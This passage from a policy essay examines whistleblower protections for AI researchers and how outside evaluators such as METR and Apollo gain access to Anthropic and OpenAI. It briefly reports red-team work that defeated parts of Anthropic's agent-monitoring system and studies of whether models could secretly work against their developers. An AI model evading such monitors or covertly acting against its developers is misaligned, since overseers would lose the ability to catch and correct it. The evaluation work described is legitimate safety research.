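A bill in Congress, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would offer broader protection. It would protect current staff, former employees, and contractors when they report security weaknesses, breaches of federal law, or a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger. The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reports that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025 and tried to pass it in the Senate by unanimous consent in late September 2026. It was still pending in November.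 If it doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in early January, it will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, expect the incoming Democratic majorities to take a close interest in AI companies, but it isn't clear what legislation those majorities will pass.

The European Union's general whistleblower directive protects people who report breaches of its AI Act, including contractors, job applicants and former staff. It also protects some public disclosures, such as those made after the authorities have failed to act on a report or when the public faces imminent danger. A researcher would still need reasonable grounds to think that a company had broken EU law, perhaps by failing to assess a serious risk as the Act requires. Someone employed in San Francisco might also struggle to enforce these rights against an American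 employer.

The table applies the three laws to four things a worried researcher might do, assuming the researcher counts as covered.

| What the researcher does | California's SB 53 | US bill, if passed | EU law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the authorities that the lab broke its own published safety plan | Protected | Protected if this also broke federal law or ignored a specific danger | Protected if this breached the AI Act |
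| Tells the authorities that a current model could soon cause mass deaths | Protected if the danger is specific and substantial | Protected if the company failed to respond properly | Protected if the lab neglected a legal duty |
| Shares evidence with an outside evaluator | Not protected | Not protected | Usually not protected |
| Posts that alignment is harder than the company implies | Not protected | Not protected | Not protected unless the post reveals a breach and meets the conditions for going public |

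The last row describes what Hubinger and Marks did. They relied on their employer's tolerance and their own standing, since none of these laws was written to protect general opinions about alignment. The row above it describes contacts like those that Balesni and Korbak say led to their dismissal from OpenAI.

A whistleblower law that protects opinions would be hard to write. If it covered every pessimistic forecast, a company could find it difficult to dismiss an underperforming researcher who had once posted one. A narrower rule could forbid employers from dismissing someone for stating a risk estimate that reveals no confidential information, while still letting them act on poor performance.

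### Reporting inside the company

SB 53 requires large developers to let covered employees report dangers anonymously within the company. According to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025), the company must send the person who made the report a monthly update and give its officers and directors a quarterly summary. This should help a researcher whose manager ignores a warning, or who is afraid to give one in person, but anonymity offers less protection on a small team.

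Anthropic's policy adds its own reporting process. Staff can go to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to at least one executive who doesn't report to that officer, and a complaint about the officer can go to a board member. Anthropic promises to investigate promptly and protect people from retaliation. But the process covers possible breaches of the policy, and Anthropic describes many of its safety plans as public goals rather than firm commitments. A researcher who thinks the company is following an inadequate plan therefore has no breach to report, and can better raise that concern by commenting on a draft risk report.

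OpenAI published a policy on raising concerns in October 2024. As with Anthropic's policy, outsiders can read the rules but can't see how many people use them or what happens to those who do. A good internal channel can make the company's decisions better informed, but it doesn't give the public any information, so the reporting gap can remain as wide as before.

### Reviewers from outside

Outside reviewers don't depend on the lab for a salary or promotion. If they also own no shares in it, they avoid a conflict of interest that labs could reduce for internal evaluators by paying them in cash rather than shares. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, though the companies give it free access to models and the computing needed to use them.

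METR's work for Anthropic's *2025 Pilot Risk Report* (2025) was more extensive than its short test of Opus 5.5. According to the report, METR saw all the redacted text and commented on whether the redactions were appropriate. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning. The companies also shared private information about how they used and monitored AI.

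Some evidence suggests that this kind of review works. A METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents and, according to METR, found several new weaknesses. METR and Redwood's findings about the attack on Hugging Face also embarrassed OpenAI. But these cases mostly concern how models and safeguards behave, so they don't show whether employees' estimates of future risk are too low.

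Anthropic's rules give it considerable control over when a full external review happens. It must arrange one only if a report covers a model that the company itself judges able to automate AI research and the public version omits information that readers need. The trust can also request a review, but Mowshowitz pointed out that it hadn't done so for the August report. Reviewers who conduct a full review must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and the trust must approve them.

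An endorsement is less informative when the reviewer depends on the lab, even if reviewers are usually honest. Suppose a reader thinks there is an 80% chance that a lab's "low" rating is justified, and that an independent reviewer would endorse 95% of justified ratings and 20% of unjustified ones. After an endorsement, the reader should be 95% confident in the rating (0.76 ÷ (0.76 + 0.04)). If a reviewer who wants to be invited back would endorse the same share of justified ratings but 60% of unjustified ones, the reader should be only 86% confident (0.76 ÷ (0.76 + 0.12)).

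### Evaluators with a desk at the lab

Anthropic began to carry out Amodei's September promise on 15 October, when it announced that it had given six people from METR employee-level access. They have company laptops and office space, and can use roughly the same internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models.

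Anthropic can't veto METR's findings. It can require narrow redactions, but METR can publicly disagree with them. These terms are better than those set three weeks earlier for the Opus 5.5 summary, which Anthropic could edit. Reuters reported that same week that both labs wanted significant control over what reviewers published, although a source said Anthropic had recently become more open.

Such access could reduce self-censorship and give outsiders more evidence. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Anthropic encourages staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. Researchers who do so are following the company's wishes, so they risk much less by talking. METR could also ask researchers privately for their risk estimates and publish the spread, which would measure the reporting gap more directly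 than anything available now.

However, six people can't examine everything at Anthropic, which has about 880 employees for each of them. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, expects them to spend most of their time just keeping up with internal documents.

Other evaluators have weaker terms or closer ties to Anthropic. SecureBio, a non-profit that is reviewing the August report's chapter on biological and chemical weapons, needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Faculty, Accenture's AI business, will also examine Anthropic, and Accenture already runs a joint business group with Anthropic. The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for Accenture's work and that a group of evaluators has publicly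 argued against such commercial ties.

OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of evaluators but thought the agreements fell well short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months to study whether models could secretly work against their developers. METR's first assessment covers misbehaviour in a single large training run, and Transluce's assessment lasts six weeks. The evaluators have no access to the company's Slack messages, and none of them will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments.

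Under its terms with OpenAI, Apollo can't publish information from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI from rumours and misunderstandings. But Apollo can't independently establish that a researcher privately puts the risk at 30%, so it could publish that opinion only if OpenAI confirmed it. Apollo is allowed to say that OpenAI refused to confirm something and to explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

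The three safety researchers OpenAI had dismissed the month before all objected to the agreements, arguing that they would make it easy for the company to hide things. Balesni recalled asking colleagues why OpenAI was still negotiating over small improvements in access when Altman had already promised much more. In CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), he says, as Korbak does, that former colleagues are frightened, and adds that they worry the company will search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. If this is true, evaluators will hear less than they need to even when they are free to interview staff.

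All of this access is voluntary. Anthropic and OpenAI chose their evaluators and can decline to renew their access, and the accord that lab leaders signed at the White House in September isn't legally enforceable. A law could give evaluators a right to access, but San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* reports that legislators removed third-party audits from SB 53 before it passed. A draft bill that two House members released in June 2026 would require independent audits and protect whistleblowers nationwide. According to Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI*, it would also override state rules on AI development for three years.
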